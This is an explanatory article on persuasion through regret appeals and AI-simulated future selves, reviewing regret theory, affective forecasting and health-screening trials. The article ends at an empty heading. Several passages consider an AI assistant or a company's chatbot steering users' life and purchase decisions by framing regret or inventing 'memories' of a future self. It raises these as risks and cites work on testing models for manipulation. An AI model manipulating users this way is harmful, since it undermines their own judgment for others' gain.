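# AI persuasion through simulated future selves and anticipated regret

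## What are appeals to anticipated regret and to a future self?

People often make choices by imagining how they will feel later, so someone who wants to influence a choice can try to change what they imagine. One way is to tell them they will regret their choice. Another is to present them with an older version of themselves, through a letter, a photograph with wrinkles added or, since chatbots became fluent, a conversation. Both methods predate AI. In the film *Casablanca*, Rick gets Ilsa to leave with her husband by telling her, "If that plane leaves the ground and you're not with him, you'll regret it."

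Rick's line is a *regret appeal*, a message meant to change someone's choice by pointing to regret they would feel later. A *simulated future self* is a chatbot, voice or avatar that speaks as an older version of the user.

A 24-year-old has a job offer but is also considering graduate school. She can't decide, so she asks an AI assistant. The assistant might answer in its own voice, "You will regret not applying." Or it might speak as her 54-year-old self and describe the thirty years since her decision.

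*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines *persuasion* broadly, as influence on a belief or action that the person could in principle resist, whether it works through good reasons or exploited biases. Both replies are persuasion in this sense, and so is a reply that sets out tuition fees and starting salaries in order to steer her. Manipulation is a narrower term, and researchers disagree about what it covers.

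### Regret, felt and expected

The standard definition of *regret* in psychology is the self-blame people feel when they realise or imagine that things would be better now had they decided differently (Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues, 2021, *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making*). If the 24-year-old takes the job, hates it by 27 and wishes she had applied, she feels regret. People feel disappointment when the option they chose turns out worse than they expected. If she enrols and the teaching is worse than she had hoped, she may be disappointed without wishing she had taken the job.

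Regret may not require self-blame. Matarazzo and colleagues ran two studies, each with 336 people, who read about a woman making a career decision and judged how she would feel. Readers expected her to strongly regret a free choice only if it turned out badly, but they expected strong regret over a choice forced by circumstances even if it turned out well. Judgments about a fictional character may differ from regret in real life, but the scenario closely matches the example of the 24-year-old. If she takes the job because she cannot pay tuition, "you will regret not applying" may be accurate but of no use to her.

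*Anticipated regret* is the regret a person expects to feel later if a choice turns out worse than an alternative. *Regulatory Mode and Risk-Taking* (Panno, Lauriola and Pierro, 2015) describes it as an emotion that people take into account while weighing risky options. Psychologists usually prompt it with a question. *Increasing organ donation via anticipated regret (INORDAR)* (O'Carroll, Ferguson and colleagues, 2012) gives two questionnaire items written for a trial in Scotland. They asked whether readers would feel regret if they did not register as organ donors in the next few months, and whether they would later wish they had. Readers answered on a scale from 1 to 7, so they could reject the suggestion by marking 1. The assistant in the example doesn't give the user that choice, because it supplies the answer along with the question.

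It also picks which regret to mention. *Action regret* is regret over having done something, such as enrolling and then dropping out in debt. *Inaction regret* is regret over having failed to do something. The same choice can lead to either, depending on how the options are presented. *What You See is What You Regret*, by Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues, gives the example of a traveller who declines an upgrade to a window seat, cannot sleep on the flight, and feels inaction regret. If the booking page had offered aisle, middle and window seats, the same traveller would have actively chosen the aisle, and would feel action regret instead. The 24-year-old's choice can also be framed either way. "You will regret not applying" treats the application as the missed chance, while "You will regret turning down the offer" treats the job as the missed chance. An assistant could write either sentence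 just as easily.

Drawing attention to an option may increase people's regret at not having chosen it. Petrova and colleagues had people bet one cent on a number from 1 to 36, sometimes under a banner listing a few "hot" numbers. In the larger of their two betting studies, with 98 people, losers reported about 4 points more regret on a 100-point scale when the winner was a hot number they had not chosen than when there was no banner. A first study with 52 people found a similar pattern but was too small to be conclusive. Regret fell as the banner grew longer. One-cent bets are very different from career decisions, and participants rated their regret after losing, so the result is limited evidence about anticipated regret. Still, an assistant that keeps mentioning one unchosen path draws attention to it in much the same way as a short banner.

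Many people believe that we end up regretting what we did not do. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec gave this belief a scientific form in *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* (1994), arguing that actions hurt more at first and inactions more in the long run. In one of their studies, 27 of 32 people (84 per cent) said their worst lifelong regret of inaction troubled them more than their worst regret of action. Richardson and Gilovich repeated that study with 2,600 visitors to a Chicago museum in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (2023). Inaction was the worse regret for 42 per cent of those asked about the last few days and 49 per cent of those asked about their whole lives. The shift over time is real but small, and lifelong regrets split almost evenly. Richardson and Gilovich point out that the visitors may have been young, which would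 have given missed chances less time to grow in memory. Even so, an assistant that told the 24-year-old "people always regret the things they didn't do" would be claiming much more than these studies support.

The word "regret" also covers very different feelings. Daniel Kahneman held that long-term regrets of inaction are mostly wistful and not very troublesome. *Varieties of regret*, the paper he wrote with Gilovich and Medvec to examine the question, found that regrets of action brought mainly "hot" emotions such as anger. "You will regret it" could therefore mean misery or just an occasional thought about what might have been.

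Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings *affective forecasting*. For example, someone might stay home from a party because they expect it to make them sad. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) followed 209 adults for a week. Participants overestimated how bad they would feel, rating the week's bad feelings at about 40 out of 100 beforehand and about 32 afterwards. But on days when they had expected to feel worse than usual, they generally did.

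Research on regret mostly suggests that people overestimate how much they will feel. In *Looking forward to looking backward* (2004), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found that subway riders overestimated how much more they would regret missing a train narrowly than missing it by a wide margin. *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* also describes people who overestimated their regret over a failed negotiation, but it found that students slightly underestimated their regret over course marks.

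A regret appeal is an affective forecast, or prediction of future feelings, that someone else makes for the listener. An outsider may predict better than the listener if they know how people in the same position felt years later, but then they could simply tell the listener how those people felt.

### The older self

The key idea behind a simulated future self is *future self-continuity*, how similar and connected a person feels to the person they will become. *Exploring the distribution and correlates of future self-continuity* (Hershfield, Brimhall and Kerbel, 2025) traces it to philosophers including Derek Parfit, who described a boy who starts smoking even though he knows it may harm him decades later. The boy does not identify with his older self and treats him somewhat like another person. On this view, saving for a pension can feel like giving money to a stranger.

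Researchers measure people's connection to their future selves by asking them to rate it. In a US government survey in late 2016, 6,394 adults rated how connected they were to the person they expected to be in five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). Hershfield and colleagues found an average of 68. The average was about 55 for the youngest group, aged 18 to 24, and about 83 for people aged 75 and over. People with higher scores also tended to have more savings, though a survey cannot show whether either causes the other.

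Young people's low scores may be partly accurate rather than a fault that needs repair, since a 24-year-old has good reason to expect to change more in five years than a 75-year-old does. A low score on this question does not show that a young person cares little about their own future.

*Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self* (2026) divides the idea further, into how vividly people can picture the older self, how connected they feel to it, and whether their feelings about it are good or bad. These parts can vary separately. The 24-year-old, for example, might picture herself at 54 in sharp detail and dislike what she sees. An aged portrait most obviously affects vividness. A chatbot that knows her goals and talks about how they turned out could affect the other two as well.

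### What each appeal asks the listener to believe

"You will regret not applying" contains several claims: that she will come to think graduate school would have been better than the job, that she will mind enough for it to matter, and that a feeling she may have at 30 or 50 should count in what she does this month. She can dispute any of them. If she asks the assistant how it knows, an honest answer would be that it is guessing, at best from what others in her position have reported.

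A simulated older self presents a prediction as if it were a memory. The MIT News article *AI simulation gives people a glimpse of their potential future self* mentions the phrase "when I was your age" as part of one system's design. A speaker who begins this way seems to be remembering rather than forecasting. People rightly give weight to a witness who was there, and this one also appears to share the listener's history and to want what is best for her. The listener has to accept, or at least play along with, the idea that the speaker is in some sense her and that the life it describes has some bearing on the one she will lead, but she doesn't have to believe that the chatbot is really speaking from the future.

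The voice is based on no more knowledge of her future than the first version was. In the MIT system, a language model draws on "future self memories" that the software has generated from the user's own answers about her present life and goals. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) call their avatars "simulations, not prophecies". In their study, *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, participants aged 18 to 28 talked with selves thirty years older about choices much like this one.

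Even a real visitor from the future could not reliably say whether a different choice would have been better. A woman of 54 who had taken the job instead of applying for the degree could report how the job went. But she would have no first-hand knowledge of the degree, and regret involves comparing the two. Richardson and Gilovich note that people romanticise the options they didn't choose, and that the worries that once held them back seem less convincing as the years pass. Her regret could therefore be sincere and still be weak evidence that she should have applied.

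The two appeals can occur separately or together. A simulated older self may describe a career it enjoyed and never mention regret, and an assistant may predict regret without playing a character. When the appeals are combined, the older self might say, "I'm 54, and I still wish I had applied," which makes a prediction of regret sound like a memory of it. Researchers have mostly studied the two appeals separately, so a strong result for one does not show that the other works, or how the combination would work.

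### What a conversation adds

A poster shows everyone the same message, and a questionnaire is not much more flexible. O'Carroll and colleagues, for example, planned to contact 14,520 people by post and give everyone in the regret group the same two items. El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons to think generative AI is riskier. It can adjust its approach to what the user has just written, it can persuade over a long exchange in steps too small to notice, and there are far too many such exchanges for humans to review.

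In the running example, the 24-year-old might object that she cannot afford graduate school. The assistant can bring up scholarships, or the simulated 54-year-old can "remember" winning one. If she says she will think about it, an assistant with memory can raise the matter again next week.

It can also use what it knows about her, though the evidence that this makes messages more persuasive is mixed. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, cite one set of experiments in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles did clearly better, and another in which personalisation made only a small difference. For a simulated future self, personal details also make the speaker recognisable, an effect that studies of tailored arguments do not test.

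A simulated future self can also look and sound like the participant. Poonsiriwong and colleagues needed only a photograph and a recording of the participant reading a standard paragraph to produce an aged, moving portrait that spoke in the participant's cloned voice. The earlier *Future You* (2024), the system MIT News describes, used text chat and an aged photo.

Raad, Huijg and van Bodegom (2026), in *Connecting people with their future self improves health beliefs, intentions and behaviour*, suggest that age filters and AI-assisted apps could show whole populations their older selves at low cost. Their aim is public health, but a seller could use the same tools. MIT News raises the possibility that a company could build a customer's future self whose life went well because she bought the product.

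These appeals raise three questions. The first is how strong they are, which is better measured by whether the 24-year-old sends in the application than by whether she found the conversation moving. The second is when they become manipulative. A friend who has known her for years might say "You will regret not applying", but so might a university's chatbot whose owner earns money on every enrolment, and the wording alone would not distinguish them. The third is whether tests can detect manipulation, ideally before a developer releases a model. Counting suspicious phrases will probably not be enough, because Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

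## How does expecting regret change a choice?

Economists traditionally model a choice by putting a value on each possible outcome, weighting it by its probability and adding up the results. In this model, called expected utility theory, the value of what people get doesn't depend on what they turned down. In 1982, Loomes and Sugden, in *Regret theory*, and David Bell, in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, dropped that assumption. They proposed that people also compare their result with what another choice would have brought. Because people expect to make this comparison, they may give up some money to avoid regret.

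### The arithmetic of regret

Suppose someone has to choose between options A and B without knowing which of several states of the world will come about. In regret theory, she chooses A when

Σ p(s) · Q( v(a) − v(b) ) > 0

Here *s* is a state of the world and *p(s)* is its probability. The outcomes of A and B in that state are *a* and *b*, and *v* is the value she would put on an outcome if it happened to her without her choosing it. *Q* turns the difference between the two values into a weight in her decision, and Σ means the sum over all the states. If the sum is negative, she chooses B.

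Regret enters the formula through *Q*. If a person gets *a* when she could have had *b*, the outcome is worth v(a) to her plus R(v(a) − v(b)), which is negative when she regrets her choice and positive when she is glad of it. If *x* is the difference in value between the two options within one state, then Q(x) = x + R(x) − R(−x). For someone who never feels regret or gladness about choices, R is zero, so Q(x) = x and the formula reduces to expected utility. Regret theory adds the assumption that Q grows more than proportionally with the difference, so one large missed gain counts for more than many small ones that add up to the same amount.

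For example, a shop offers a customer insurance on a laptop worth 900. The insurance costs 10, and she has a 1 per cent chance of losing the laptop. For simplicity, we assume that each unit of money is worth the same to her, however much she gains or loses.

| | Laptop lost (1%) | Laptop safe (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy insurance | −10 | −10 |
| Decline | −900 | 0 |
| Difference | +890 | −10 |

Without regret, the sum is 0.01 × 890 − 0.99 × 10 = 8.9 − 9.9 = −1.0, so she declines. With regret, suppose Q(x) = x + 0.001·x·|x|, where |x| is the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. Q(890) is about 1,682 and Q(−10) is −10.1. The sum becomes 16.8 − 10.0 ≈ 6.8, so she buys.

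The 0.001 is an invented figure for how heavily regret weighs on her. If we call it *k*, the sum is −1 + 7,822*k*, which turns positive once *k* passes about 0.00013. For a customer with a *k* of 0.0001, the sum is about −0.2, so she declines. The salesman then describes the evening she opens her bag on the train and finds it empty, her thesis gone and the insurance form still in her pocket. If that doubles her *k*, the sum rises to about +0.6 and she buys, although the price, the loss and the odds have not changed.

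Loomes and Sugden's formula has no term for vividness, so this is an extension of their theory. A vivid story might also work by making the loss feel more likely. A customer who feels no regret would still buy if she treated the 1 per cent chance as more than about 1.1 per cent. A purchase alone would not show whether the story had worked through regret or through the perceived chance of loss.

A lottery ticket that costs 10 and has a 1 per cent chance of paying 900 produces the same differences between buying and not buying, +890 and −10. The customer who buys the insurance should therefore buy the ticket too, even though the insurance removes a risk and the ticket adds one. Aversion to regret is different from caution, and a regret appeal can push people towards a gamble as well as away from one.

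Experiments support the psychology behind the formula better than its precise predictions. In *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007) report that direct tests of the predictions gave mixed results, but that people do feel regret about forgone outcomes and do take it into account before choosing. In one study they describe, patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, showed no regret when their gambles went wrong and seemed to choose by expected value alone. People without the damage showed regret in both their feelings and their choices.

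### Finding out about the other option

A customer who declines laptop insurance will find out if she loses the laptop, but someone who declines a lottery ticket usually never learns whether it would have won. The regret Bell described comes from learning how things turned out, so people who don't expect to find out have less regret to fear.

Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues tested how expecting regret affects choices in *Consequences of regret aversion* (1996). They offered participants a safe gamble and a risky one, and varied which gamble's result they would see regardless of their choice. Participants tended to choose the gamble whose result they would see anyway, safe or risky, and so avoided learning whether the other gamble would have been better.

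Consumers reacted similarly in hypothetical scenarios that Zeelenberg and Pieters describe. In one, participants chose between an established telephone company and a smaller, riskier one. They were more willing to choose the riskier company if they read that a local magazine would soon review it, and less willing if the magazine would review the established one. The review would appear too late to help them choose, so it could only affect what they knew afterwards.

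Van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2011), in *Regret aversion and the reluctance to exchange lottery tickets*, found that many people refused to swap their lottery ticket for another, even when offered a bonus. More agreed when their ticket came in a sealed envelope. Because they had never seen its number, they could not later recognise it as the winner, which kept them from anticipating regret.

In the Dutch postcode lottery, the organisers draw a winning postcode, and everyone living there who bought a ticket wins a large cash prize. Residents without a ticket learn that they would have won too. Zeelenberg and Pieters (2004), in *Consequences of regret aversion in real life*, argued that fear of regretting not having bought a ticket should make the postcode lottery more successful than an ordinary national lottery. Seeing a neighbour win could also cause envy, but in their 2007 review Zeelenberg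 and Pieters reported that envy could not account for the regret effects they had found. Wolfson and Briggs, in *Locked into gambling*, suggested that players of the English National Lottery can put themselves in a similar position by always using the same numbers, since they would find it intolerable to see those numbers come up in a draw they had skipped.

Real lotteries differ in many ways besides feedback, including their prizes and advertising. In *Limits on Regret as a Tool for Incentive Design*, Araujo, Imas and Wilson (2024) isolated the effect of feedback by running the same lottery with and without it. They asked 320 students in Pittsburgh how much money they would turn down to enter a draw with a top prize of $250 and an average payout of 61 cents. Half the students had a fixed ticket on their desk and always saw whether it would have won. The others received a ticket only if they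 entered.

When students had to set one price for all thirty draws, those with a fixed ticket valued the lottery at 64.5 per cent of its average payout, and the others at 58.5 per cent. Regret theory predicts a difference in this direction, but this one was small enough to be due to chance. When students could change their price after each draw, the effect reversed. In the first round, those with a fixed ticket valued the lottery at 81 per cent and the others at 92 per cent. Araujo and colleagues think people enter a repeated lottery partly to see how it pays, and students with a fixed ticket lack this reason because they will see the results anyway. They also tried a version modelled on the postcode lottery, in which groups of five shared a ticket, and it did no better. When they repeated the experiment online with 981 participants, feedback made no difference. They suspect the online participants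 were not paying enough attention.

Feedback can influence choices, but the effect is fragile, and it is more plausible for a single decision than for a repeated one such as going to the gym. Applying to graduate school by a deadline is closer to a single decision.

If the 24-year-old from the earlier example takes the job, she will never find out how graduate school would have gone. According to regret theory, this should make her worry less about regretting her choice. But her simulated 54-year-old self can invent an answer, describing the classmates she would have had and the work they went on to do. It can also cover thirty years of outcomes in a few minutes, and Zeelenberg and Pieters argue that people anticipate regret when they expect to learn the outcomes of both options quickly.

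Participants in the feedback experiments expected real information, such as a winning number or a published review, so the experiments don't show that an invented account would have the same effect. *New psychology research uncovers a "hidden source" of regret* (Sanchez, 2022) describes research which found that people may regret a decision less when they can see the option they gave up than when it remains uncertain. A vague hint about the life she missed might therefore trouble the 24-year-old more than a detailed description.

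### Acting and holding back

Regret theory's formula depends only on outcomes, so two people who lose the same amount and could have had the same alternative should feel the same regret. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in 1982 that people don't expect this. They described two investors who had each lost $1,200, one by buying a stock and the other by keeping the same stock. A large majority of the students they asked thought the buyer would feel more regret.

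Other researchers repeated this result so often that by 1995 Gilovich and Medvec called it the most frequently replicated finding in research on how people think about what might have been. Stronger evidence supports it than supports their own claim about lifelong regrets of inaction. But the investor study measured what readers expected a fictional person to feel, and later work showed that the result depends on the circumstances.

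Zeelenberg and Pieters describe a later study in which participants read about a football coach whose team had just lost. Participants thought the coach would feel more regret about changing the line-up if the team had been winning before that match, but more regret about leaving it alone if the team had been losing. After a run of defeats, people expect a coach to do something, so doing nothing becomes the unusual choice. Similarly, when a product turned out badly, shoppers generally felt more regret if they had switched brands than if they had bought the same one again, but a bad experience with the old brand protected them from regretting the switch. Zeelenberg and Pieters conclude that people regret a decision less when it is easier to justify.

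This lets a persuader change which choice seems unusual without changing the outcomes. If an assistant tells the 24-year-old that most people with her grades apply to graduate school, not applying starts to look like the unusual choice that she would have to justify. Telling her that most people in her field start working straight away has the opposite effect, and both statements could be true.

### Regret that people predict and regret that they feel

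A choice depends on the regret a person predicts, before she can find out whether the prediction is right. *Looking forward to looking backward*, the paper that reports interviews with subway riders, also reports a laboratory test of such predictions, which Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008) describe in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*. Participants played a game based on *The Price Is Right*, in which they arranged household products by price in two orders and bet on one. They lost narrowly if the order they had rejected was correct, and clearly if both were wrong. Participants who were asked to predict their feelings expected to regret a narrow loss more than a clear one, but those who actually lost narrowly felt no more regret than those who lost clearly.

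The explanation in *Looking forward to looking backward* is that people are very good at avoiding self-blame and don't realise how good they are. A rider who has just missed a train, for example, can blame the ticket machine.

This fits a broader pattern called the *impact bias*, the tendency to overestimate the strength and duration of one's emotional reactions. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective forecasting*, give two causes. People focus on the event they are imagining and forget how much else will be going on in their lives. They also fail to foresee how quickly they will make sense of what happened, which helps them recover. At 30, the 24-year-old would have friends, deadlines and perhaps a child to think about, and would probably have found good reasons why the job had been the right choice.

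Gilbert also argued, in a talk covered by Medical Xpress (2008), that people compare alternatives when they imagine an experience but tend not to think about them once they are having it. Regret depends on such a comparison, so it should fade when people stop making it.

Fernandez-Duque and Landers challenged the laboratory result by rerunning the game with 92 students and no consolation prize. The original experimenters had offered losers one, which may have made losing feel like a small win. Students marked their regret on a line 225 millimetres long. Those who imagined a narrow loss averaged 104, while those who really lost narrowly averaged 146, so the students had underestimated their regret. A real narrow loss also seemed to affect what students did next. In a card game that followed, 78 per cent of those who had really lost narrowly refused to risk their winnings on one more card,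 compared with 33 per cent of those who had only imagined it.

That gap depends partly on whom the researchers left out. They excluded 12 of the 30 students in the real narrow-loss group because these students hadn't believed some part of the set-up. The excluded students had reported much less regret, averaging 95. Including them would lower the group's average from 146 to about 125 and halve the gap with the students who imagined losing. The study is too small to overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that people overestimate regret mainly when they have an easy way to console themselves. *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* reported mixed results for negotiations and course marks, which is further evidence that people don't always overestimate regret.

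None of these losses had much in common with choosing a career. If people do overestimate their regret, though, they will sometimes pay too much to avoid it. *Looking forward to looking backward* compares this to buying emotional insurance that people don't need. In the laptop example, the customer whose *k* was 0.001 would be right to buy unless her real regret was less than about an eighth of what she predicted. The customer whose *k* was 0.0002, who bought only after hearing the salesman's story, would be wrong to buy if hers was less than about two-thirds of what she predicted. People who are close to undecided are the easiest to sway with a regret appeal, and a modest error in predicting regret matters most for them.

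The customer is unlikely to discover her mistake, because once she has bought the insurance she will never learn how she would have felt without it. If she keeps her laptop, she may just feel relieved. A salesman can therefore keep appealing to an exaggerated fear of regret without customers proving him wrong, which is one reason to ask whether the appeal is manipulative. A simulated 54-year-old who says she still wishes she had applied goes further, because she claims the regret has lasted thirty years. Some regrets last that long, but people tend to overestimate how long their feelings will last, so the listener may find the claim more believable than she should.

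## Do people act differently when asked to anticipate regret?

People who expect to regret skipping a flu shot are more likely to get one. If the thought of regret motivates them, a doctor, an advertiser or a chatbot could change their behaviour by bringing it up. But the link may also exist because people who already plan to get the shot expect to be sorry if they miss it. Unlike surveys, randomised trials can separate these explanations. Most of the trials on regret concern health.

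### What the surveys found

*Anticipated Regret and Health Behavior* (Brewer, DeFrank and Gilkey, 2016) combined 81 studies with a total of 45,618 participants. Anticipated regret correlated .50 with intentions and .29 with behaviour. An earlier meta-analysis, *Anticipated regret as an additional predictor in the theory of planned behaviour* (Sandberg and Conner, 2008), found almost the same correlations, .47 and .28, though only eight of its studies measured behaviour.

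Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. For behaviour, the correlation of .29 gives about 8 per cent. Suppose half of 200 people get vaccinated, and the 200 are divided equally into those who expect more regret and those who expect less. A correlation of .29 would mean that about 65 of the 100 who expect more regret get vaccinated, compared with about 35 of the 100 who expect less.

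Anticipated regret predicted behaviour better than some beliefs about risk did. In studies that measured both anticipated regret and how serious people thought the illness was, Brewer and colleagues found that behaviour had a correlation of .26 with regret and .11 with perceived seriousness.

Most people in these studies expected to regret inaction more than action. In nine of ten vaccination studies that measured both, people expected to regret skipping the vaccine more than getting it. Kahneman and Tversky's students expected the reverse for the two investors. Brewer and colleagues suggest that people who ignore medical advice find it harder to avoid blaming themselves. This fits the earlier finding that people regret a decision less when they can justify it.

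Lorimer, McCormack and colleagues (2024), in *Testicular self-examination*, asked 567 men how much they would regret not examining themselves in the next month, and how relieved they would feel if they did it rather than deciding not to. The men's intentions to examine themselves correlated with both expected regret (.48) and expected relief (.59). These correlations don't show that prompting regret changes behaviour. A man who already thinks the examination is worthwhile would probably expect both feelings, so his answers may partly reflect a decision he has already made.

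Some studies measured anticipated regret first and behaviour later, and they found correlations at least as strong as other studies did. This makes it less likely that people adjusted their answers to fit what they had done. But people may have already intended to act a certain way, and that intention could explain both the regret they anticipated and what they did. Even if anticipated regret influences people, asking about it may not make them anticipate more of it.

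### The trouble with counting only those who reply

Regret questions are usually part of a survey, and answering any questions about a behaviour can change that behaviour, which psychologists call the *mere measurement effect*. A good trial therefore needs one group that gets no survey and another that gets the survey without the regret questions.

Sandberg and Conner's *A mere measurement effect for anticipated regret* (2009) reports a trial with 4,277 women due for cervical screening. All the women received an invitation and a leaflet. One group of 1,500 also received a questionnaire about screening, and another 1,500 received the same questionnaire with questions about regret added. Attendance was 21 per cent in the group without a questionnaire and 26 per cent in both of the others. Sending a questionnaire seemed to raise attendance, but adding the regret questions did not raise it further.

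The results look very different for women who returned their questionnaires. Of these, 44 per cent attended after the ordinary version and 65 per cent after the version with regret questions. Only 21 per cent of the control group attended, which makes it look as if a few questions about regret tripled attendance. O'Carroll, Steele and colleagues (2013) called the effect "quite remarkable" in *Anticipated regret to increase uptake of colorectal cancer screening in Scotland (ARTICS)*, their plan for a much larger trial.

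However, the 21 per cent covers every woman in the control group, including those who would not have returned a questionnaire. The 44 and 65 per cent cover only women who completed and returned one, and these women were probably more likely to attend anyway.

The Scottish organ donation trial, INORDAR, shows how much people who reply can differ from people who don't. Of those who completed the questions they received, 39 per cent later registered as donors, compared with 1.4 per cent of everyone else. The attitude questions can't explain this gap, because the rate was highest, at 43 per cent, among people whose short form had no attitude questions.

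Comparing the 44 per cent with the 65 per cent seems fairer, since both figures cover women who replied, but the regret questions may have changed who replied. A woman with doubts about screening might return a form with neutral questions about it, but not one with questions about whether she would regret not going. The women who returned the regret form would then be keener on screening on average, even if the questions had changed nobody's mind.

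The totals also give a reason for doubt. In each questionnaire group, about 390 of the 1,500 women attended. Suppose 300 women in each group had returned the form:

| | Attended, of 300 who replied | Attended, of 1,200 who did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questionnaire | 132 (44%) | 258 (21.5%) | 390 |
| With regret questions | 195 (65%) | 195 (16%) | 390 |

If the regret questions led 63 more women to attend among those who replied, they must also have led 63 fewer to attend among those who did not. It is hard to see why questions these women never answered would have kept them away. A difference in who replied would explain both halves of the table.

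If far fewer than 300 women answered the regret questions, the questions could have affected those women without changing the overall results enough to detect. But Sandberg and Conner randomly chose who received the questions, not who answered them, so the fair test compares everyone in the groups they were assigned to. This comparison, called *intention-to-treat* analysis, found no benefit from the questions.

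### Three Scottish trials

The larger trial went ahead in 2013. Scotland's bowel screening programme posts adults aged 50 to 74 a kit every two years for collecting a stool sample at home and sending it back. In *Anticipated regret to increase uptake of colorectal cancer screening (ARTICS)*, O'Carroll, Chambers and colleagues (2015) randomly divided 60,000 of these adults into three groups. One group received only the usual letter saying that a kit was on its way, the second also received a health questionnaire, and the third received the letter and the same questionnaire with two regret questions added.

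The regret questions made almost no difference to how many people returned a kit. The share was 57.3 per cent with no questionnaire, 56.9 per cent with the ordinary one and 57.4 per cent with the regret questions. Among people who sent back their questionnaires, 90.3 per cent of those given the ordinary version and 91.3 per cent of those given the regret version returned a kit, a gap of one point compared with 21 points in the cervical screening trial.

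O'Carroll and colleagues did find a larger difference among people who replied but said they were not fully determined to return the kit. In this subgroup, 84.6 per cent of those who got the regret questions returned it, compared with 80.4 per cent of those who did not. The researchers concluded that regret questions might help people with weaker intentions, provided those people read the questions.

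A simpler possible explanation is that the regret questions affected who counted as less determined, because the questionnaire asked about people's intentions after the first regret question. About 37 per cent of people who answered the regret version fell into that subgroup, compared with 29 per cent of those who answered the ordinary one. The extra people may have been fairly determined ones who gave slightly lower ratings after thinking about regret. Suppose they returned kits at the same rate as determined people in the ordinary group, about 94 per cent. Moving them into the less determined subgroup would raise its return rate from 80.4 to about 83.6 per cent, without changing anyone's behaviour. The remaining difference between the regret and ordinary versions would be about one point, the same as among everyone who replied.

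The cervical screening trial had found a benefit only among women with strong intentions, the opposite of the pattern in ARTICS. When two trials find effects in opposite subgroups, chance and sorting are more likely explanations than a real effect that moves from one subgroup to the other.

INORDAR had a more discouraging result. Small earlier studies had looked promising. In a pilot, 21.8 per cent of people who answered regret questions said a month later that they had registered as organ donors, compared with 13 per cent of those who answered only questions about their feelings towards donation. But participants reported their own registration, and someone who has said they would regret not registering may be reluctant to admit that they didn't.

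In the full trial, *Anticipated Regret and Organ Donor Registration* (2017), O'Carroll, Shepherd and colleagues used the national donor register instead. They posted packs to 14,509 adults and had the register searched six months later. Among the 9,208 eligible people who were not already donors, 6.4 per cent of those who got the short form had registered, compared with 5.3 and 5.4 per cent for two longer questionnaires without regret questions. The rate was lowest, at 4.5 per cent, among those whose questionnaire asked about regret.

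The group that received the regret questions registered less often than the short-form group, by more than chance would easily explain. But the fairest comparison is with the group whose questionnaire was identical except for the regret questions, and that difference (5.4 against 4.5 per cent) could easily be chance. The results therefore don't show that the regret questions put people off.

O'Carroll and colleagues suspected that other items in the questionnaire were responsible. All three longer versions asked people to rate unpleasant statements, including that signing a donor card was the surest way to bring about one's own death. A later experiment, *Randomised trial of the effects of omitting affective attitudes on intention*, gives this idea some support. Non-donors who answered regret questions along with such statements rated their intention to donate at 4.43 out of 7 on average,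 compared with 4.95 for those who answered regret questions without them.

INORDAR also shows that expected regret can strongly predict who will register even when asking about it does not increase registration. Among the 191 people who completed the regret version, half of those who expected more regret registered, compared with 15 per cent of those who expected less. Yet the group as a whole had the lowest registration rate in the trial.

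One objection to both trials is that many people never read the questions. About two-thirds of those who received a questionnaire in ARTICS didn't return it, and nearly nine in ten didn't in INORDAR. A third Scottish trial partly avoided this problem by using the telephone. *A pilot telephone intervention to increase uptake of breast cancer screening* (Chambers, O'Carroll and colleagues, 2014) describes the plan to call women in poorer areas who had missed an appointment. Some would get a reminder, some a reminder and help with their concerns, and some both of these plus questions about regret. *Regrets?* (O'Carroll and Chambers, 2016), which summarizes all three trials, reports that the regret intervention again failed to increase attendance significantly. But with 856 women in four groups, this trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

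### Putting regret into one's own words

A rating scale takes a few seconds to fill in, so it may not make people think hard about regret. *Testing autonomous motivation as a mechanism of anticipated regret intervention techniques* (Baldwin, Rochefort and Rothman, 2025) tested a more demanding task with 263 students in Dallas who had not yet had that season's flu shot. One group imagined catching flu that a shot would have prevented, and wrote down why they might regret their decision. A second group rated how much they would regret it, and a third did neither.

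Nearly everyone in the writing group could think of a reason for regret. They also felt more strongly that getting vaccinated was their own choice and mattered to them, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation compared with students who did neither task. But neither task had a direct effect on students' intentions or on whether they reported getting vaccinated by the following spring.

Baldwin and colleagues did find an indirect effect. Writing about regret increased this sense of personal motivation, and more motivated students were more likely to get vaccinated. The first link comes from random assignment, but the second is a correlation, and students who care about their health might score higher on motivation and also get the shot for other reasons. The study also fell short of its target of 318 participants, so it could have missed a small direct effect. Still, writing about one's own reasons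 looks more promising than rating regret, and a chatbot could easily ask people to do it.

Some interventions address people's predictions about their feelings without aiming to make those feelings stronger. *Interventions to Engage Affective Forecasting in Health-Related Decision Making* (2018) is a meta-analysis of attempts to help patients choose better by addressing such predictions. That aim differs from getting more people to return a kit. Correcting someone's overestimate of future regret, for example, might make them less likely to act.

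### Regret lotteries

In a *regret lottery*, as in the Dutch postcode lottery, people who did not take part still learn whether they would have won. To encourage vaccination, organisers could draw names from everyone in a city but pay only the winners who had been vaccinated.

Brewer and colleagues describe employers using versions of this idea to get staff to complete health assessments, and researchers using similar schemes to encourage weight loss and help patients take their medication. The medication scheme may have helped some patients.

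Regret lotteries also offer money, so outperforming no lottery would not show that regret was responsible. A vaccination regret lottery would need to be compared with an otherwise identical lottery without the regret element, as Araujo and colleagues did with students. They found no reliable advantage for the regret version. Ideally, health records would confirm who got the vaccine.

### Do people push back?

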